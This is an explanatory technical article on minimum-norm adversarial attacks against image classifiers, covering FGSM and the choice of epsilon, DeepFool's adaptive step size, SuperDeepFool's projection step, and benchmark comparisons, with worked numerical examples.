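# Adversarial attacks that search for the smallest perturbation and set their own step size

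## FGSM and the choice of ε (2013–2014)

An adversarial example is an input altered to change a classifier's prediction, usually in a way people barely notice. In a famous case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an attacker adds a faint, noise-like pattern. An adversarial attack is a procedure for producing such inputs. Attacks are a security threat, but they are also used to measure robustness, because the size of the smallest change that fools a classifier indicates how robust it is.

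Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that deep networks misclassify images after imperceptible changes, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their attack was a slow numerical search that weighed the size of the change against the classifier's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes little computation, but its user must choose the size of the change, ε (epsilon), in advance. Researchers developed many later attacks because nobody had a good rule for choosing ε.

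### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, here an image written as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In the example it is 0.42 if the first class is correct and 2.3 if the third is.

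Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇L. Each entry of ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel's value increases. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all the entries. A query is one forward or one backward pass, and an attack's computation is usually measured in queries. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's architecture and weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an attack with this access as a whitebox attack.

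### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered input and the original. Researchers measure its size with an ℓp norm. Take an image of four pixels and δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2):

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, 0.2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.5.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, 3. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)

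An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel a little, while an ℓ0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount.

The minimum perturbation of an input is the smallest δ, in a stated norm, that changes the prediction. It solves a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in the ℓ2 norm and required a particular wrong label, whereas the version above accepts any wrong label. The minimum perturbation moves x to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another, and a minimum-norm attack searches for that point. In a fixed-budget attack, as Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) formulate it in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, the attacker instead sets a budget ε and disturbs the output as much as possible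 while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Solving the minimisation exactly is infeasible for networks of practical size. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such networks can encode any Boolean formula, so a fast exact attack would also quickly solve logic problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. This worst-case result does not establish how hard the problem is for an ordinary trained network, but attacks in practice also only approximate the minimum.

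Any attack that finds an adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. If the example is at distance 0.05, anyone can run the classifier on it and confirm that the minimum is at most 0.05, but the attack may have missed another example at 0.01. If an attack finds no adversarial example, the model may be robust at that input, or it may exhibit gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them.

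Researchers can check how loose the bound is only on small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on the handwritten digits in MNIST and used a formal verification program to find the true minimum. A strong iterative attack came within about 12% of it on average in ℓ∞. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's answer, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. Marro and Lombardi took the best result of seven attacks on small networks and found an average overestimate of only 2.04% to 4.65%. These figures are encouraging, but the networks were chosen for being small enough to verify. Where exact methods cannot run, researchers can compute a certified lower bound, a distance within which provably no adversarial example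 exists. In the MNIST experiments of *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's upper bound for networks with ordinary or adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), and the true minimum lay between the two bounds.

### From one input to a whole model

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when perturbations up to ε are allowed. Written with the minimum perturbation δ*, it is

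ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs x with ‖δ*(x)‖ₚ > ε

where an input that the model gets wrong from the start has a minimum perturbation of zero. Suppose five inputs have minimum perturbations of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero at 12/255. Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the measured curve by putting the distance an attack found in place of the true minimum. Since that distance can only be too large, the measured curve can only be too high, and robust accuracy as published is itself an upper bound.

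One run of a minimum-norm attack is enough to plot the curve of accuracy against ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, recommends sorting the adversarial examples by distance and sweeping a threshold across them. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each ε, or a binary search over ε for each input.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the fact that many digital images store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything below 1/255 of the range from black to white. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer for two images that differ by less than that in every pixel.

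They then considered a linear model, whose output wᵀx is the weighted sum of the pixel values. A perturbation δ changes the output by wᵀδ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the output increases most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε·sign(w). With n weights of average magnitude m, the output grows by εmn. For a fixed ε, this increase is proportional to n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit shift the output by about 0.8, and the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image shift it by about 150.

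Random noise does so little because its contributions to the same sum have random signs and cancel on average. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the contrast on MNIST. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, whereas adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are linear enough. Designers favour components such as ReLUs because near-linear behaviour makes a network easier to train. Near x, then, the loss should roughly follow its tangent, L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δᵀ∇L. The gradient now plays the part of w, and the best perturbation within the limit gives FGSM:

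x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

The method worked on every kind of model tested except those built to be strongly nonlinear. At ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of perturbed MNIST digits. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. At ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The panda was misclassified at an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

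Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples. That explanation has held up less well than the method, which only requires that the signs of the gradient give a useful direction. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still saw no consensus on the mechanism. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation, in which the images that a standard network confidently assigns to any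 one class spread through about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's image space, so every image lies close to every class.

### One number for step and size

FGSM takes a single step that moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is therefore also ε, unless clipping to the valid pixel range reduces it. The user sets both the step size and the perturbation size by choosing ε.

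Repeating the step separates the step size from the budget ε. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, recomputed the gradient and repeated, clipping the total change so that no pixel moved more than ε from its original value. Their rule for the number of steps gave 20 at ε = 16. In this iterative version, the step size, the budget and the number of steps are all hyperparameters, meaning settings chosen before the attack runs. The single-step version has only ε, which they describe as "a hyper-parameter to be chosen".

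If ε is too small, the step stops short of the decision boundary and the prediction stays correct. The user learns that this ε failed on this image, but not how much further away the boundary was. If ε is too large, the attack may succeed with a perturbation many times bigger than necessary, which is a poor measure of how fragile the model is. It can also fail, because the gradient describes the loss near x and a long step leaves that region. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that on some datasets FGSM left some images correctly classified even at very large ε. With no general rule for choosing ε, they used the smallest value that fooled the model on 90% of the data. This single value was too large for most images.

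On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, increasing ε had little effect over much of the range tested. Kurakin and colleagues attacked a standard classifier on 50,000 images with ε between 2 and 128 on the 0–255 scale. Even the smallest values halved its accuracy, which then stayed about level up to ε = 32 and fell towards zero only as ε approached 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that FGSM's error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for ε from 2 to 32.

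A large ε can also change what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues defended 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that its pixels are nearly all black or white and that people read the perturbed digits easily. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested slightly larger values by altering digits so that people would read them as a different digit. Changes made by hand succeeded 26% of the time within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 88% of the time within 0.4. Robust accuracy measured at 0.4 counts a model as correct if it keeps its original answer on those images, even though that answer is now wrong.

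The field settled on conventional perturbation budgets. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports a best robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no reasons in the literature for these values, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes the usual ℓ∞ budget to habit.

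This habit matters because the ranking of models can change with ε. Risse and colleagues compared four defended CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞. At 1/255 the adversarially trained model was the best, with 38% errors. At 4/255 it had 68% errors, while a model trained on a different robust loss had 57%. At 8/255 the adversarially trained model was the worst of the four, with 92%. Scionis and colleagues found similar instability in current defences. When they moved ε away from RobustBench's value, 17 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. One way to avoid this problem is to give each image its own ε, and Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) later built an FGSM in *Foolbox* that searches for it.

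### The smallest sufficient ε for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes no search is necessary. Let f(x) = wᵀx + b, and let the prediction be the sign of f(x). Suppose f(x) is positive. To reach the boundary, where f = 0, the perturbation must satisfy wᵀδ = −f(x). If no pixel may move by more than ε, pixel i can lower the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, so all the pixels together can lower it by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁. The boundary comes within reach when ε‖w‖₁ equals f(x). The case of negative f(x) is the mirror image, so in general

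ε* = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

If f(x) = 1.2 and w = (3, −1, 2), then ‖w‖₁ = 6 and ε* = 1.2/6 = 0.2. The perturbation δ = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) changes the score by −0.6 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −1.2, bringing it to exactly zero, and any ε slightly above 0.2 flips the prediction. FGSM produces the same δ because the direction that lowers the score fastest also raises the loss fastest, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues could call FGSM exact for logistic regression. With ε = 0.1 the attack fails, and with ε = 1 it succeeds but uses a perturbation five times larger than necessary.

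### A curved boundary

Real decision boundaries are curved, and a small example shows the effect. Let the classifier be the sign of f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, and let the input be (2, 2), ignoring the limits on pixel values. The boundary f = 0 is an ellipse centered at the origin that extends 2 units along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. At (2, 2) the score is 4 + 16 − 4 = 16, so the point lies outside the ellipse, in the positive class.

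In the ℓ2 norm, the nearest boundary point is about (1.386, 0.721), at a distance of 1.419. In the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate can shrink by up to ε, and f falls most when both shrink by the full amount. The solution is therefore a point (t, t) on the diagonal, where 5t² = 4 gives t = 0.894 and ε = 2 − 0.894 = 1.106. The minimum perturbation differs between the norms. The ℓ∞ solution has an ℓ2 length of 1.564, which is more than 1.419, and the ℓ2 solution changes one coordinate by 1.279, which is more than 1.106.

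FGSM happens to pick the right direction here. The gradient of f at (2, 2) is (4, 16), and since both entries are positive, the attack lowers both coordinates by ε. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on ε. With ε = 1 it lands on (1, 1), where f = 1, and fails. With ε = 1.2 it lands on (0.8, 0.8), where f = −0.8, and succeeds. With ε = 3 it lands on (−1, −1), where f = 1, and fails because the step has gone through the ellipse and out the other side.

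## DeepFool: a step size computed from the classifier (2015)

On the ellipse, FGSM worked only if its user guessed a suitable ε. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015, instead uses the classifier's score and gradient at the input to roughly estimate the distance to the boundary. It moves the input that far and repeats the calculation from the new point until the prediction changes, so the user doesn't have to choose ε. The main version uses the ℓ2 norm, and small changes to the formulas adapt it to other norms.

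### The nearest point on a flat boundary

Take again a linear classifier with two classes, which predicts the sign of f(x) = wᵀx + b. As before, a perturbation reaches the boundary when wᵀδ = −f(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given length can change the score: |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. Every δ that reaches the boundary therefore has a length of at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Only a δ parallel to w attains this minimum, so the solution is

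δ* = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Adding δ* moves x perpendicularly onto the boundary, which is an orthogonal projection. With the earlier values f(x) = 1.2 and w = (3, −1, 2), ‖w‖₂² is 14 and δ* is (−0.257, 0.086, −0.171), with a length of 0.321. The ℓ∞ solution from the previous section, (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), has a smaller maximum change per coordinate, 0.2 instead of 0.257, but a greater length, 0.346.

### Repeating the jump on a curved boundary

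Near any point, a differentiable classifier roughly follows its tangent, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ. The gradient takes the place of w, and the formula for the linear case gives a jump to the place where the tangent reaches zero:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

The tangent is only an approximation, so the jump usually misses the real boundary. DeepFool then computes a new score and gradient at xᵢ₊₁ and jumps again. It stops when the prediction changes, and the perturbation is the sum of all the jumps.

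For the ellipse, f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 and the gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂). At (2, 2) the score is 16, the gradient is (4, 16) and its squared length is 272. The first jump is −(16/272)·(4, 16) = (−0.235, −0.941). The next ones follow in the same way:

| Point | Score f | Length of the next jump |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 16 | 0.970 |
| (1.765, 1.059) | 3.60 | 0.392 |
| (1.614, 0.697) | 0.547 | 0.085 |
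| (1.571, 0.623) | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |

The score f in this example curves upwards in every direction, so its tangent lies below it, and f is still slightly positive where the tangent reaches zero. However many jumps follow, the points approach the boundary without crossing it, and the prediction never changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same tendency in practice, so they multiplied the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. In the example, this lengthens the total perturbation of (−0.431, −1.380) from 1.446 to 1.475 and moves the point to (1.561, 0.592), where f = −0.16, so the attack succeeds.

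The true minimum is 1.419, so DeepFool's answer is 1.9% too long before the overshoot and 3.9% too long after it. The 1.9% error arises because each jump is the shortest way from the current point to the estimated boundary, but several jumps in different directions need not add up to the shortest way from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the algorithm greedy for this reason and gave no guarantee that it finds the minimum.

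From inside the ellipse, DeepFool instead jumps too far. At (1, 0.5) the score is −2 and the gradient is (2, 4), which gives a jump of (0.2, 0.4) to (1.2, 0.9). The score there is 0.68, so the prediction has changed and the attack stops. The jump crossed the boundary 79% of the way along, so the perturbation is about 27% longer than necessary even in that direction, before any overshoot is added.

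### Gradient descent and Newton's method

To lower a positive score f by ordinary gradient descent, an attacker moves x to x − α∇f(x) and has to choose the step size α. DeepFool makes the same move but sets α = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂². Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the two-class algorithm as gradient descent with an adaptive step size that is "automatically chosen at each iteration". In the ellipse example, α falls from 0.059 to 0.043, 0.013 and 0.0007 as the point approaches the boundary.

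The formula also makes the jump independent of the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 changes no predictions but makes the gradient ten times larger. A gradient-descent step with a fixed α would also become ten times larger, but DeepFool's α becomes ten times smaller, so its jump stays the same.

The rule for α comes from Newton's method, the standard way to solve an equation f(x) = 0 numerically. With one variable, it moves to the point where the tangent is zero, x − f(x)/f′(x), and repeats. An image has thousands of variables and the attack has only one equation, so the tangent is zero at infinitely many points. DeepFool moves to the nearest one, a variant called the normal flow method. Newton's method converges very quickly near a solution, which explains why the scores in the table shrink so fast.

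In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) proved that the two-class version of DeepFool reaches the boundary if the gradient changes slowly enough and does not become too small, and if the boundary is close enough to the input. ReLU networks do not strictly meet the first condition, because their gradient jumps where linear regions meet. The theorem also does not guarantee that the point reached is the nearest one on the boundary.

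### Choosing the nearest class

With more than two classes there are several boundaries to choose from. Let y be the predicted class. Another class k overtakes it where the logits f_k and f_y are equal. For every k, DeepFool computes the difference between the logits, f_y − f_k, and the difference between their gradients, w_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_y. The estimated distance to the boundary with class k is

d_k = (f_y − f_k) / ‖w_k‖₂

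DeepFool selects the class with the smallest d_k and jumps towards it, by a perturbation of length d_k in the direction of w_k.

The nearest class may not have the second-highest logit. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 5, class A has 4 and class B has 2, and the gradient differences have lengths 0.5 for A and 3 for B. Class A is (5 − 4)/0.5 = 2 units away, and class B is (5 − 2)/3 = 1 unit away.

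For a linear classifier, the inputs that receive label y form a convex polyhedron with at most one face for each competing class, and DeepFool finds the nearest face exactly. For a neural network, DeepFool approximates this region with a new polyhedron at every iteration, so the class with the nearest face can change during a run.

### Other norms

For a general ℓp norm, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. In the distance formula, the ℓ2 length of w_k becomes its ℓq norm, where q = p/(p − 1). For ℓ∞, q is 1, so the distance is

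d_k = (f_y − f_k) / ‖w_k‖₁

and the jump is d_k · sign(w_k), which changes every pixel by the same amount.

On a linear classifier with two classes, this amount is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁, which equals ε*, the smallest sufficient ε from the previous section. DeepFool also moves in the same direction as FGSM. In the numerical example, DeepFool computes 0.2 and, in one step, produces the same perturbation as FGSM does if the user chooses ε = 0.2. The overshoot then raises the step size to 0.204.

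On the ellipse, the ℓ∞ version lowers both coordinates by 0.8 in the first jump. The totals after the next three jumps are 1.067, 1.105 and 1.106, and 1.106 is the true ℓ∞ minimum. DeepFool finds the minimum here because both entries of the gradient stay positive, so every jump follows the same diagonal. In a real network, the gradient's signs differ from point to point, so a pixel can go up in one jump and down in the next. The total perturbation, unlike FGSM's, then doesn't have the same size at every pixel.

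The ℓ1 version is the other extreme and puts the whole change on the one pixel with the largest gradient difference. In the linear example, the first pixel would change by 0.4 and the others would stay the same. On a real image, such a change can easily push the pixel out of the valid range from 0 to 1. DeepFool's formulas leave out this range, although the definition of the minimum perturbation includes it. FAB, a 2020 attack, reuses DeepFool's linearisation and accounts for the range.

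### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks and compared it with FGSM and with the numerical search of Szegedy and colleagues. They divided the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image and averaged the ratio over the test set. The table gives this average and the time per image, measured on a 2015 laptop for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a graphics card for ImageNet.

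| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not tested |
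| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not tested |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. It found slightly smaller perturbations than the numerical search did, in less than a thirtieth of the time. It was 4 to 10 times slower than FGSM, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times smaller on the small datasets and 13 to 25 times smaller on ImageNet.

The comparison with FGSM exaggerates DeepFool's advantage in two ways. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, which is efficient in ℓ∞ but inefficient in ℓ2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments using the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, the advantage fell to a factor of 1.9 to 3. FGSM also used a single ε, the 90% value from the previous section, whereas DeepFool had a separate distance for each image. Some of DeepFool's advantage therefore came from setting the size for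 each image, which an FGSM user can also do by searching for ε.

### How a crude attack changes the conclusion

In the second set of experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training copies of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. One copy of each network trained only on DeepFool's adversarial examples and another only on FGSM's, both for five epochs (passes through the training set) at half the learning rate. A third copy continued training on the original images.

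Training on DeepFool's examples increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network, while training on FGSM's examples sometimes reduced it. Error on ordinary test images fell slightly with DeepFool's examples and rose with FGSM's. Network in Network had a test error of 11.5% after training on the original images, 11.2% after training on DeepFool's examples and 21.2% after training on FGSM's. For LeNet on MNIST, the errors were 1%, 0.8% and 4.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reduced the error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84% with adversarial training, but they used a modified loss rather than training on the altered images alone.

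Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large to train on. To test this, they trained networks on images with DeepFool's perturbations multiplied by 2 and by 3, and the resulting networks were less robust. Perturbations this large can change which digit an image shows. In one of their figures, a 1 gradually turns into a 7, so a network trained to call the result a 1 learns the wrong label.

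They then tested whether the choice of attack also affects how robust a network appears. They trained Network in Network on FGSM's examples, this time at a tenth of the original learning rate, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both attacks. By DeepFool's measure, the network became less robust in the first extra epoch. FGSM did not detect this drop, and it overestimated the overall effect of the training.

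This argument assumes that DeepFool measures robustness accurately, and DeepFool was also used to evaluate the networks trained on its own examples. Later work found that it has the same weakness as FGSM, to a lesser degree. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, with and without pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values inside the network. DeepFool's median ℓ2 distance was 0.40 without pooling and 0.90 with max-pooling, so pooling seemed to more than double the robustness. With their stronger attack, SuperDeepFool, the distances were 0.16 and 0.21, an increase of only about 30%.

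### Two tests for a minimal perturbation

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, the first author of the DeepFool paper, also co-wrote *SuperDeepFool*, which begins by checking how close DeepFool comes to finding the smallest perturbation. Nobody can compute the smallest perturbation for a large network, but any candidate must pass two geometric tests.

The minimum perturbation ends on the boundary, so any shorter perturbation in the same direction must leave the prediction unchanged. To test whether DeepFool's perturbations are minimal, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled them by factors γ between 0.2 and 1, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-18, and recorded how often the scaled versions still fooled the network. If the perturbations were minimal, the success rate would collapse as soon as γ dropped below 1. It collapsed only at about 0.9, so DeepFool had typically gone about 10% too far,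 much more than its built-in 2% overshoot. They suggest this happens because DeepFool stops as soon as it lands anywhere in the wrong region, as it does in the example that starts inside the ellipse.

The other test checks the perturbation's direction. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the smallest perturbation should be parallel to the gradient at the point where it reaches the boundary, and the cosine of the angle between them should be 1. DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger network that researchers often use on CIFAR-10. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, nearly perpendicular to the gradient. On the ellipse the angle is 15 degrees.

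If a perturbation fails either test, a smaller one exists. A perturbation can pass both tests without being minimal, because the straight line from the input to a point on the far side of the ellipse may also meet the boundary at a right angle.

A line search easily corrects excess length by shortening the perturbation until it only just fools the network. On a standard WRN-28-10, it reduced DeepFool's median distance from 0.19 to 0.16, but SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without a line search, so most of DeepFool's error on this network was in the perturbation's direction. On one adversarially trained network, however, the line search reduced DeepFool's distance from 1.36 to 1.13, close to SuperDeepFool's 1.09.

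### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool corrects the direction with one extra operation. It runs DeepFool from the original input x₀ until the prediction changes at some point x̃, and computes the gradient w there (with several classes, the gradient of the new class's logit minus that of the original class). It then treats the boundary as a flat surface through x̃ at a right angle to w, and moves to the point on this surface nearest to x₀:

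x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)ᵀw / ‖w‖₂²) · w

This is the same projection as in the linear case, but it starts from the original input and uses the gradient at the boundary. The new point may not be adversarial, so DeepFool runs again from there, and the two operations alternate.

On the ellipse, DeepFool reaches (1.569, 0.620), a distance of 1.446 without the overshoot. The projection moves this point to (1.253, 0.820), slightly outside the ellipse, and a second run of DeepFool returns it to the boundary at (1.240, 0.785), where the distance is 1.433. Another round reduces it to 1.425, and further rounds approach the true minimum of 1.419.

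The projection does not work on its own. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that repeating it either aligns the perturbation with the gradient or shrinks the perturbation to nothing, so they tried combining projections with DeepFool's jumps on a CIFAR-10 network. Plain DeepFool had a median distance of 0.15 and used 14 gradient computations per image. One jump followed by three projections gave 0.14, one jump and one projection gave 0.13, and three jumps and one projection gave 0.11. Jumping until the prediction changed and then projecting once gave the best result, 0.10 with 32 gradients. They speculate that this works best because repeated projections may undo progress towards the boundary.

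The gain was largest on the networks on which DeepFool had done worst:

| Network | DeepFool: median ℓ2 distance (gradients) | SuperDeepFool: median ℓ2 distance (gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, standard training | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) |
| Defended MNIST network | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) |

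For the first of these networks, the paper reports a DeepFool distance of 0.26 in this comparison but 0.19 in the line-search experiment. With either figure, DeepFool's median is at least about twice SuperDeepFool's. On the defended MNIST network, DeepFool also failed on 6.6% of the images, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them. The iterative attack ALMA found a somewhat smaller median distance there, 1.26, but took 1,000 gradient computations, compared with 52 for SuperDeepFool.

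The ℓ∞ version of SuperDeepFool uses the corresponding ℓ∞ projection. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it reduced the median perturbation size from DeepFool's 0.031 to 0.019 and from 0.043 to 0.027. The conventional budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Measured with DeepFool alone, the first network would seem to withstand that budget on about half of the images, but SuperDeepFool fooled it on half of the images at about 4.8/255.

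Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also fine-tuned a WRN-28-10 on SuperDeepFool's examples and compared it with a network trained on examples from DDN, another ℓ2 attack. They tested both networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that was not used in the training. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, the network trained on SuperDeepFool had a robust accuracy of 38.1%, against 29.6% for the one trained on DDN. In ℓ2 with a budget of 0.5, the difference was much smaller, 68.1% against 67.5%.

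The SuperDeepFool paper gives convergence results for the jump and the projection separately, but not for their combination. A version that aims for a particular wrong class failed on 1.8% of images, and the paper does not establish why. It also acknowledges that gradient masking can defeat SuperDeepFool, as it can any attack that depends on gradients.

### DeepFool against later attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions, with default settings and at most 2,000 queries per image. Its main measure, optimality, compares the distances an attack finds with the smallest distance any tested attack found for each image. An attack that always matches the smallest distance scores 100%.

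On five CIFAR-10 models in ℓ2, the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool averaged 40.6%, among the five worst results, while DDN averaged 92.9%. In ℓ∞, DeepFool averaged 46.8% and FGSM 62.9%, the reverse of the 2015 result. Much of the difference comes from FGSM's ε, because Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful ε on each image. With ε chosen this way, FGSM's single step along the sign of the gradient came closer to the minimum than DeepFool's several steps.

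DeepFool's advantage was that it needed little computation, using 81 forward and 80 backward passes on the undefended ℓ2 model, against 1,000 of each for DDN. Its accuracy varied widely between models. It scored 67.2% on the undefended model, 27.1% on a model with a form of adversarial training, and 0.9% on a model whose defence obscures the gradients. On that last model it changed the prediction on every image, but with perturbations far larger than other attacks needed. A user who looked only at the success rate would have missed the problem, and one who looked only at the distances would have judged the model extremely robust.

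DeepFool's results also depend on the implementation. On the undefended model, Foolbox's version succeeded on every image, the original code on 96.3% and the version in ART, another attack library, on 78.1%. ART's version used all 2,000 queries it was allowed and scored 47.9%, against 67.2% for the other two. Cinà and colleagues also found a programming error in a third library, TorchAttacks, that could make DeepFool crash.

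*AttackBench* did not include SuperDeepFool, so the evidence for its gains comes from its developers' own tests. Scionis and colleagues left DeepFool and SuperDeepFool out of the pool of seven minimum-norm attacks they assembled in 2026, but one attack in that pool, their own APGDmin, sets its starting radius with the same kind of first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool uses.

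### The settings that remain

DeepFool's user no longer chooses ε, but the algorithm still has hyperparameters. Foolbox lists four of them:

- The overshoot η is 0.02 by default. It adds 2% to the length of the perturbation, and a larger value would inflate every distance in the same proportion.
- The step limit is 50. If the prediction has not changed by then, the attack fails.
- The number of candidate classes is 10. Each class needs its own gradient, so considering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 1,000 backward passes per iteration. Foolbox therefore considers only the most likely classes. This saves a great deal of time, but a class with a low score and a nearby boundary, like class B in the example above, can drop out of the list.
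- The score can be the logit or the cross-entropy loss, and the default is the logit.

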